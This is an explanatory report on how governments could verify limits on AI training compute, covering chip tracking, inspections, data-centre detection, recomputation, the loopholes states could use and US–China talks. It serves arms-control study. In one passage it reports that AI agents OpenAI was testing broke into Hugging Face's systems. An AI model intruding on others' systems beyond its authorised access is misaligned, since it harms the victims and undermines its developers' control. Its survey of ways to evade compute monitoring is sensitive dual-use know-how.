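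The model provides a second estimate of the computation used. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model that uses one trillion weights for each token and trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If this figure is far below the hardware estimate, the chips may also have done other work.

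### Following chips from the factory

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. A state could divide a training run among many ordinary-looking buildings, but the chips inside them would still have come from a few factories.

A chip registry would give each chip an identity number at the factory and record every later sale, move and disposal, much as New START's database did for missiles. Ansari thinks governments could build one with ordinary engineering and no new science. But it would start with gaps, because companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and smugglers have moved some through third countries to avoid American export controls.

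Chips could also help to prove their own location. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds of the server sending the number, the chip must be no more than 1,500 km away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart identify the secret key as the weak point. Anyone who extracted it could put it in another device, which could then reply in place of a chip that was somewhere else.

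*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where exported chips are, who is using them and for what. It focuses on methods that the United States could introduce within about a year, and suggests that they could later help monitor international agreements. Export rules are easier to enforce than an international agreement in one respect, because the American government can require its own companies to add tracking features to the chips they sell. Under a treaty, China would have to trust those features too, or supply its own and persuade the Americans to trust them.

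### Inspecting the declared chips

The simplest check is on-site inspection. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none are removed. They think this could start immediately if governments granted access. Baker estimated in 2023 that inspecting the data centres used for the largest training runs would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

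Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a state declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere, the sampling formula from nuclear safeguards gives the number of random checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing:

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/1,000</sup>) ≈ 300

Smaller shortfalls take far more work to find.

| Chips missing from 100,000 | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection | What the missing chips could do in 30 days |
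|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 100 | 2,950 | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| 16 | 17,100 | 1.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |

The last column assumes H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The calculation also assumes that an inspector can recognise a genuine chip, but a state could leave a dummy with the right number on it. According to work that Ansari cites, the most thorough audits, in which engineers would take sample chips apart, are not yet feasible.

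Inspectors learn nothing about undeclared chips by sampling declared ones, however many they sample. They could find all 300 in place while another 100,000 were running in an unlisted building. Iraq's nuclear fuel similarly passed its inspections while the country was building a separate enrichment industry elsewhere.

### Looking for undeclared data centres

An H100 can draw about 700 watts, and the surrounding servers, network equipment and cooling roughly double that. The 30,000 chips in the example would need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. A site of that size needs a large electrical connection and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. It also gives off heat that infrared cameras may detect. Small training runs are much harder to spot. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

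*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, puts the threshold for detecting a site at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning any mix of chips with the computing power of that many H100s. The figure comes from a single analysis, so smaller sites may also be detectable, but few researchers have studied how well a government could hide a site. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a site with the same computing power will use less electricity and be harder to detect.

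Whether this detection threshold is good enough depends on the limit in the agreement. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to perform three amounts of computation, again assuming 40 per cent utilisation.

| H100-equivalents at the hidden site | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
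| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 30,000 | 1 day | 10 days | 96 days |

If an agreement banned only runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a site of 10,000 chips, too small for satellites to find, would need most of a year to complete a banned run. That would give other states time to hear from an informant or notice a suspicious purchase. If the limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the same site could exceed it in three days, and satellite analysts might not look at the building until long afterwards.

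Insiders may be the best way to find small sites. A secret data centre needs builders, electricians, network engineers and AI researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and interviews with staff, alongside ordinary intelligence work. These methods need little new technology and have good precedents. But Biopreparat had existed for more than a decade before its first senior defector reached the West, so an agreement that had to catch a three-day violation could not rely on informants alone.

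### Finding out what declared chips are doing

An owner can also break an agreement at a declared data centre, for example by using the chips to serve customers for most of the year and to train a forbidden model the rest of the time. Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same chips as training, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. They can find this out in several ways without reading all the owner's data.

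The first is attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries a valid signature, records which programs it has loaded and signs the record with its key. An inspector can then confirm remotely that the record came from a genuine chip. Nvidia's H100 already has a version of this for customers who do not want a cloud company to see their data.

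That feature protects customers against a cloud company, but under a treaty it would have to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it to a laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections on Intel processors, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage. Ansari also reports that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, though the company planned to add this. A frontier training run, which produces one of the most advanced models of its time, uses thousands of chips. Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer not to have built in a secret way around the checks.

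Network taps avoid some of these problems because they are separate devices. Inspectors place them on the cables between chips, or where data enters and leaves a group of chips. A tap can calculate a fingerprint of the data instead of keeping the data itself. The fingerprint is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters even one digit of the original. The owner cannot later claim that the chips exchanged something else, and the inspectors cannot work out the data from the fingerprint. But the owner may still fear that the tap leaks data, and the inspectors may fear that the owner has tampered with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for a solution that does not require a processor both sides trust.

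A fingerprint proves only that the owner has not changed its story, so inspectors also need recomputation, which means repeating samples of the work:

1. The owner keeps a log of everything the chips did, including the code, the data and regular copies of the model's weights.
2. The inspectors pick parts of the log at random.
3. The owner sends those parts to a small group of computers that both sides have examined and now guard together.
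4. Those computers repeat the work and compare the results with the log and the fingerprints.
5. The inspectors learn whether the results match, but do not see the model or the data.

The sampling formula applies here too. If an owner divides a year's work into 10,000 parts and falsifies 100 of them, the shared computers could repeat about 300 parts at random, only 3 per cent of the work, and have a 95 per cent chance of including a false one. An honest repeat may not match exactly, because chips round off numbers differently when they add them in a different order. Inspectors have to allow for small differences without letting falsified work pass. A cheat might also write code and data that look innocent and produce the right answers when repeated but still help to train a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues list tests for such disguises among the problems researchers have yet to solve.

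The last method is to measure electricity use. Power meters can show that chips were busy when the log records them as idle, but they reveal little about what the chips were computing. In a study that Ansari describes, a program identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time from power use, network traffic and other signals. Even though nobody in the study was trying to fool the program, that rate would mean about 50 mistakes in every 1,000 jobs.

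| Method | What it can show | State of development in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Ready to use |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how hard the chips worked | Ready for rough estimates, unproven against deliberate disguise |
| Attestation | Which programs a chip loaded | On sale for commercial security, too weak against a hostile government |
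| Network taps | Whether logged data matches what passed along the cables | Small trials |
| Recomputation | Whether a sample of logged work produces the declared result | Small trials, with no complete and secure procedure |

Inspectors could combine the results in what researchers call compute accounting. They would add up the hours the chips were available, subtract the hours whose use they had verified, and check whether the rest would be enough for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors verified 99 per cent of them, the remaining 1 per cent could still perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is an eighth of the computation for a 10<sup>26</sup> run, but enough for twelve runs of 10<sup>24</sup>. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants, where a 1 per cent error can hide enough plutonium for many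 bombs.

States could instead limit what a group of chips can do. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a finished model sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart, who call this approach especially promising, describe a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. It could answer customers' questions but would be of little use in a larger training run, and inspectors could confirm the arrangement by looking at the cables. Ansari is more sceptical, because developers are learning to train models over slow connections and have already trained ones with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, so limiting connections may still work for the largest runs, but a treaty that relied on it would need regular revision.

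### The main proposals

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, which set out much of the approach, concluded that two kinds of preparation would reduce the foreseeable difficulties of checking large training runs to ones that governments had managed with nuclear weapons. Engineers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what was on them, and governments would have to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. Baker noted that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, as when American and Soviet inspectors checked medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

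Two years later, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification. Three are technical: features inside the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters backed by recomputation. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In a complete system, each layer could in principle verify compliance without the others. If each had an even chance of catching a violation and they were independent, a violator would escape all six less than 2 per cent of the time (0.5<sup>6</sup>). In practice the layers would overlap. For example, a state that chose its staff carefully and watched them closely would weaken all three human layers at once.

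Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed conditions that would make verification difficult. In their scenario, developers can spread training over many small data centres, new algorithms quickly get more out of the same chips, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may also have to cover. One of their schemes would install special-purpose verification devices in data centres and send confidential calculations to a separate data centre that both sides had checked. They were much less hopeful about verifying AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

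Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) went furthest by drafting a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require its approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and restrict research into more powerful AI. For comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

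The limit of 16 chips, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, works well for the upper threshold because a group of that size would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But the same group could pass the lower threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in 18 days, so developers could break the approval rule on unmonitored chips. Developers who obeyed the law would still follow the rule, but inspectors could not enforce it by watching the monitored sites alone.

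The newest of these proposals, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), came out on 24 November 2026, five days after the summit in Shenzhen. In it, Chinese and Western researchers look for ways to turn shared safety goals into specific claims that each country could check. They group the methods into oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and want the two countries to develop methods that both can trust. That could ease the problem of one government having to rely on the other's chips and devices. The paper is less ambitious than the draft treaty, which may make it more useful to two governments that have so far agreed only to general promises about AI.

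Some of the same people worked on several of these proposals. Baker led two of them, Aaron Scher worked on three, and Miles Brundage contributed to both the Oxford report and the six-layer plan. The proposals' agreement that compute is the best thing to count is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be.

### How soon the checks could be ready

The researchers disagree considerably about timing.

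| Source | What it would take to verify |
|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Most methods need years of research, but inspectors with enough access could start soon |
| Baker and colleagues | Human methods could come first, while technical ones need substantial progress |
| Harack and colleagues | Rules for data centres are not verifiable today, but could be within a few years of serious effort |
| Scher and colleagues | The treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now |
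| Ansari | Meters inside chips need 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread |

The sharpest disagreement is between the Oxford report and the draft treaty, mostly over how much access states would allow. The treaty would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and its drafters accept that sensitive information might leak. The Oxford report, by Harack and colleagues, assumes that governments would refuse this risk, so its approach has to wait for devices that protect secrets. Coe and Vaynman's work on failed arms control suggests that the Oxford assumption is safer. A government frightened enough of AI might accept the inspectors, but until then it has most reason to reject the methods that could start immediately.

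Ansari's longer estimate is for features inside the chips, which become widespread only as companies replace old hardware. Devices that attach to existing chips could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one such device in less than two years. Ansari adds that delay has its own drawbacks, because the advantage of having so few chip factories may not last, and the methods most useful for a treaty are also the least developed.

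### Calls for tools, and the first trials

In July 2026, people inside the AI companies asked for help developing such tools. The request followed an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

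On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Willison 2026). They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

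The signatories asked for the means to slow down together, but did not promise to do so. This is much like the work of the seismologists who designed a monitoring network before there was a test-ban treaty. In August, IFP, an American policy institute, recommended that Washington use its talks with China on AI to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. The essay proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it. Amodei considers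 the evaluators the key to checking any promise about pace. They could tell Americans what an American company was doing, but they would not help the US government check a laboratory in China unless the Chinese government let them in too.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still opposed a complete pause. Amodei also wants the United States to pursue cooperation with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls make verification simpler by concentrating chips in fewer countries. But the controls also partly conflict with cooperation, because a Chinese company that has smuggled chips has good reason to leave them out of a declaration, and its government may not want to reveal how many got through.

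Panda advises governments to prepare the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Some of the engineering has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two trials, one by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, and one by the start-up Lucid Computing.

Amodo is building a trial system that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on power analysis and on memory wipes, which would show that no other model is hidden in a chip's memory. In one version, the inspector fills the memory with random data and asks for all of it back. If the chip returns everything quickly, it had no room to keep anything else.

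Lucid has fitted measuring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster and invited attempts to defeat it. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Its findings are therefore more useful than a demonstration by the developers, since the main doubt about nearly all these methods is whether they would work against a government determined to cheat. Both trials are still very small. A rack holds a few dozen chips at most, while the training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the example used 30,000 chips.

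## What a limit on compute would miss and what it would reveal

Even with a perfect count of chips and operations, a government would not know how dangerous its rival's models are. Compute is a proxy for danger, and the two can diverge, just as warheads multiplied in the 1970s while both superpowers kept to their launcher limits. A developer can get more out of each operation, let a finished model reason for longer, divide training among several sites, train on a stronger model's answers, or obtain that model's weights.

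### More capability from the same computation

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability halves at a steady rate, the amount needed after t years is

C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> × (1/2)<sup>t/h</sup>

- C<sub>0</sub> is the compute needed today.
- h is the halving time in years.

Suppose a treaty bans unapproved training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP because a dangerous capability currently takes that much. If the compute needed halves every year, the same capability will take 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in three years, an eighth of the limit. A legal run just under the limit would then produce a model that would take about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today.

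The actual rate is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was about eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That estimate covers models up to 2023, so it is only a rough guide to the next three years. The table uses the same H100 chips and 40 per cent utilisation as the earlier examples.

| Halving time | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 96 days | Time needed at a hidden site with 10,000 H100s |
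|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 30,000 | 9½ months |
| 2 years | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10,600 | 3½ months |
| 1 year | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,750 | 36 days |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,300 | 13 days |

Better algorithms therefore weaken detection as well as the limit on compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, a site of 10,000 chips, near the smallest that satellites can detect, would need only five weeks by the third year to reach a capability that would originally have taken it most of a year.

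A compute limit might slow this drift, because developers find better methods partly by running experiments, which also need chips. But AI systems now do some of the research. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that a typical Anthropic engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as two years earlier. Code volume is a poor measure of scientific progress, but the increase is a reason not to treat the old halving time as the fastest possible.

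### Getting round the limit on training

A model can also become more capable after training. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* that longer reasoning can add new abilities without another training run. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o3 model solved about 76 per cent of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI test, and about 88 per cent when it used some 170 times as much computation.

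Producing one token takes about two operations per weight, compared with six in training. A model with a trillion weights that writes a million tokens of reasoning therefore uses about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, one fifty-millionth of the compute in a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run. A treaty that counted only training would not count this. But a government that had the model reason at this length about 100,000 problems a day would need roughly 6,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, and probably more in practice. Inspectors who counted chips could notice that many, but they would also have to know what the chips were doing.

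A state that wanted to hide a training run could divide it among several sites. Six sites with 5,000 H100s each would together hold the 30,000 chips in the example, but each would draw only about seven megawatts and be half the size of the smallest site that satellites can be expected to find. If slow connections between the sites halved the chips' useful speed, the run would take a little over six months instead of three. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban on large runs to encourage such splitting, although developers with nothing to hide prefer a few big data centres. Inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small sites.

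Developers can also divide a run between companies. One company could train a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and pass the weights to another, which trains it with the same amount again. The finished model has had 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training, but neither company has crossed the limit. A treaty could close this loophole by counting all the computation in a model's history, but inspectors would then have to trace that history across companies and countries.

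In a method called distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to reproduce a stronger model's answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger R1. Training a model with 30 billion weights on ten billion tokens of such answers takes 6 × 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>10</sup>, or 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest group that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could do this in a little over three days. The copy is usually weaker than the original, and somebody has to train the original first. Distillation would therefore undermine a limit most if some developers were allowed to train much stronger models than others could and sell access to them.

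Stealing a model's weights requires almost no computation. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes just over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and no later agreement can recall the copies. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that centre closely. This could work for new models, but not for those whose weights have already spread.

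### Three ways to tighten the limit

The parties could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but it would have to fall even if their monitoring did not keep up. If it halved every year, the threshold after three years would be 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To keep the same warning time, monitors would have to find hidden sites of 1,250 chips instead of 10,000.

Inspectors would also have to account for declared chips more precisely. At the earlier site with 100,000 H100s, the unverified 1 per cent of chip time was enough for an eighth of a banned run. Under the third-year threshold, it would be enough for a whole run. To keep it to an eighth, inspectors would have to verify almost 99.9 per cent of the chip time.

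Someone would also have to decide how fast the threshold should fall. A fixed schedule would avoid a new negotiation every year, but it could easily be too fast or too slow. A technical committee could adjust the threshold to match actual progress, but only if developers told it about their best training methods, which are among their most valuable secrets.

A second option is to limit the research that makes training more efficient, as the draft treaty would. A new method may be a few lines of code that a researcher can test on a handful of chips, so inspectors would have to interview staff and read records of experiments. This would be at least as intrusive as inspecting a biology laboratory, and probably less conclusive.

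The early history of nuclear physics suggests that ideas are hard to contain even when their discoverers try. In the late 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep their work on nuclear fission secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites Katja Grace's finding that his effort had at best limited success, and Toby Ord's account of how Soviet spies got past the American bomb project's security. A ban on research might still deter large, organised programmes, because whistleblowers could expose them, but it could not give a rival much assurance about small ones.

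The third option, a cap on each country's total chips, would cover long reasoning and divided training runs as well as single large runs. According to Goldstein, Anthropic expects the pace of progress to depend entirely on compute if AI systems do most AI research, and the cap would also fit that future. But it would only slow the effect of better algorithms, and it would do nothing about weights that had already spread.

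The cap would also limit the computing capacity available to hospitals and ordinary businesses, which use the same chips. Goldstein reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has more than tripled every year since 2022. If capacity would otherwise triple each year, a three-year freeze would leave the world with about a twenty-seventh of what it would have had.

Inspectors would need a complete count of existing chips and continuous access to the factories that make them, similar to the access American inspectors had at the gates of Votkinsk. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory, a claim Taiwan's government rejects. The United States and China would have to agree on whose permission the inspectors needed before they could work there.

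### What the monitors would learn

All these options require more access, which would give away more secrets. To examine the problem, Daley imagines a fairly modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would declare any training run above a certain size before it began and let a joint technical body monitor it. They could keep developing AI as fast as they liked, but neither would be taken by surprise.

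To check a declared run, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. From this they could also learn how quickly the host country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres serve its armed forces. A series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments. An analyst who combined those reports with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records might work out when the company's next model would be ready.

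A register of data centres would also be a list of targets. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack the infrastructure needed for it. A state that took this threat seriously would have the same reason as Iran to keep inspectors away from whatever had survived or escaped attack.

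### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

People usually expect better technology to make verification easier, because it can detect more while intruding less. Daley argues that in AI it could also reduce the room for agreement, through a feedback loop:

1. The inspected state worries about what its rival could infer from the monitoring data, so it restricts the data.
2. With less data, the rival is less certain that the state is complying.
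3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's own government point to this uncertainty and demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the inspected state more worried about its secrets.

AI speeds up the loop because a program that is better at finding a forbidden training run is also better at extracting secrets from the same records. The inspected state also has to consider future programs, since a rival can store the data and analyse it again years later.

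Coe and Vaynman's model shows how this could happen. In the invented case used earlier, B would comply if A had at least a 0.32 chance of detecting an attempt, and no deal was possible if inspections raised A's prospects in a conflict above about 11.6. A deal is therefore possible if a feed of chip data gives A a detection chance of 0.35 and prospects of 11.4. If new software then raises the detection chance to 0.6 and A's prospects to 11.8, the deal fails, even though A would be much better at catching cheats.

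B could respond by sending less data, since the better software needs less of it to detect a violation. Whether improved monitoring helps or hurts therefore depends on whether it gets better faster at detecting cheating or at extracting secrets. Daley gives no past case in which better monitoring ruined an agreement, and in some Cold War cases it helped. Better satellites helped make the 1972 missile limits possible, and better seismic data allowed the Americans to ask for fewer inspections. But those instruments mostly observed large objects and earth tremors from outside. Records from inside a data centre contain far more that is worth stealing, so the concern is reasonable even without a precedent.

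The third step of the loop has a clearer precedent in the test-ban debates. Decoupling was physically possible, and opponents of a ban could always assume the conditions that made it easiest. For a compute limit, governments would have to decide how large a hidden run they needed to detect, how soon, and with what probability. Some objections would expose real weaknesses, but Daley expects others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

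### Filterability and its limits

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring channel should separate the answer about compliance from other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. New START's warhead covers were a simple example.

A cover hides one object at one moment, but a data centre produces a continuous stream of records. The designers of a monitoring system would therefore have to test what someone could learn by asking many permitted questions and combining the answers with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley accepts that these results do not show that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile government, and calls that a conjecture.

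A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. In principle, a developer could prove that a recorded training run used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP while keeping the code, data and weights secret. But the proof would cover only the records used to produce it. It could not show that there were no other chips, or that 10<sup>26</sup> was still a safe limit. People would still have to decide how much risk a government should accept and who should judge ambiguous evidence, and an intelligence service could still learn the same secrets from other sources.

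Daley also wants experts to test the monitoring methods before governments commit to positions. The tests would rest on agreed assumptions about the cheater, with disclosed funding and independent replication. If the details could help a violator, a panel that both sides trusted would keep the methods secret but publish the conclusions and their uncertainty. Such a process might have exposed the US Air Force's overestimate of Soviet earthquakes much sooner.

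The test-ban scientists worked together for two decades, which Daley thinks is far too slow for AI. Monitoring would also have to be fast, because if inspectors discovered a forbidden run only after the developer had finished the model and copied it, they would be too late to prevent it.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Most proposals for checking compute borrow from nuclear arms control, and critics have questioned whether the comparison holds. Panda, who wrote about its problems with Chris LaRoche in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, still considers it useful in some areas, including verification. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development,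 and experts disagree about its risks.

Unlike uranium, chips emit no radiation. Inspectors can find specks of enriched uranium in a building years after the material was handled there, but a chip keeps no such trace of the model it trained, so a suspect site would be harder to inspect. The difference matters less for finding the site, because radiation did not lead anyone to Iraq's enrichment industry or to Iran's plant at Natanz.

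The ability to copy weights is a more serious problem. Material accountancy can reveal a theft of plutonium, at least if the amount is large enough to measure, because the theft leaves a gap in the accounts. It also works for chips, but there is no equivalent for weights, because copying a model leaves the original in place and an inspector who checks the stock will find nothing missing.

The third difference is that a lead in AI might be decisive. In a June 2026 report that Goldstein quotes, Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, a few hundred extra warheads changed little. If a few months' lead in AI could give one country lasting dominance, its rival could not safely miss even one hidden run. Panda and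 McKeon note that governments find it harder to set worst cases aside when a technology is more consequential.

A decisive lead would also remove the leader's reason to agree. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who reach a similar conclusion about nuclear history. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for an international atomic authority because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb.

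Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive, and that uncertainty may help negotiators. A government unsure of staying ahead has some reason to want warning of what its rival is doing.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ, because we also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the nuclear record, but not to copy its institutions. In 2023, Baker made the narrower, cautiously optimistic claim that, with enough preparation, inspectors could check large training runs.

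The critics have not refuted this, since most of their objections are about what governments would want to limit and whether they would agree to it. But Baker wrote before models that reason at length were widely used. Inspectors might successfully check training runs and still miss a growing share of what makes a model dangerous.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about these dangers but have not agreed to monitor each other. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier, led the two sides in New York, where the Americans proposed a way for the governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

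Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Stan writes that the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). But Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, still called it artificial intelligence in its own announcement (*Urgent*, 2026).

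Bessent said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models, but by mid-November officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). The White House did not define an incident, and the country with the problem would apparently decide whether to report it. In Daley's imagined agreement, by contrast, a state would have to declare a large training run in advance and let monitors check it.

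In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) concludes that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control and have no means of verification or enforcement. Lonergan compares them to the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were meant to make rivals less secretive and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. A prompt call about a model that had escaped its developer's control could be very valuable, but the other government would learn nothing from it about models whose owners had decided to keep quiet.

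The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added no monitoring. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026), and a government losing access to chips has little reason to reveal how many it already has.

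American officials have also resisted giving the talks a larger purpose. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The two governments did plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Experts could use such an exchange to begin the joint technical work that Daley recommends, if both governments let them discuss how to check each other's claims.
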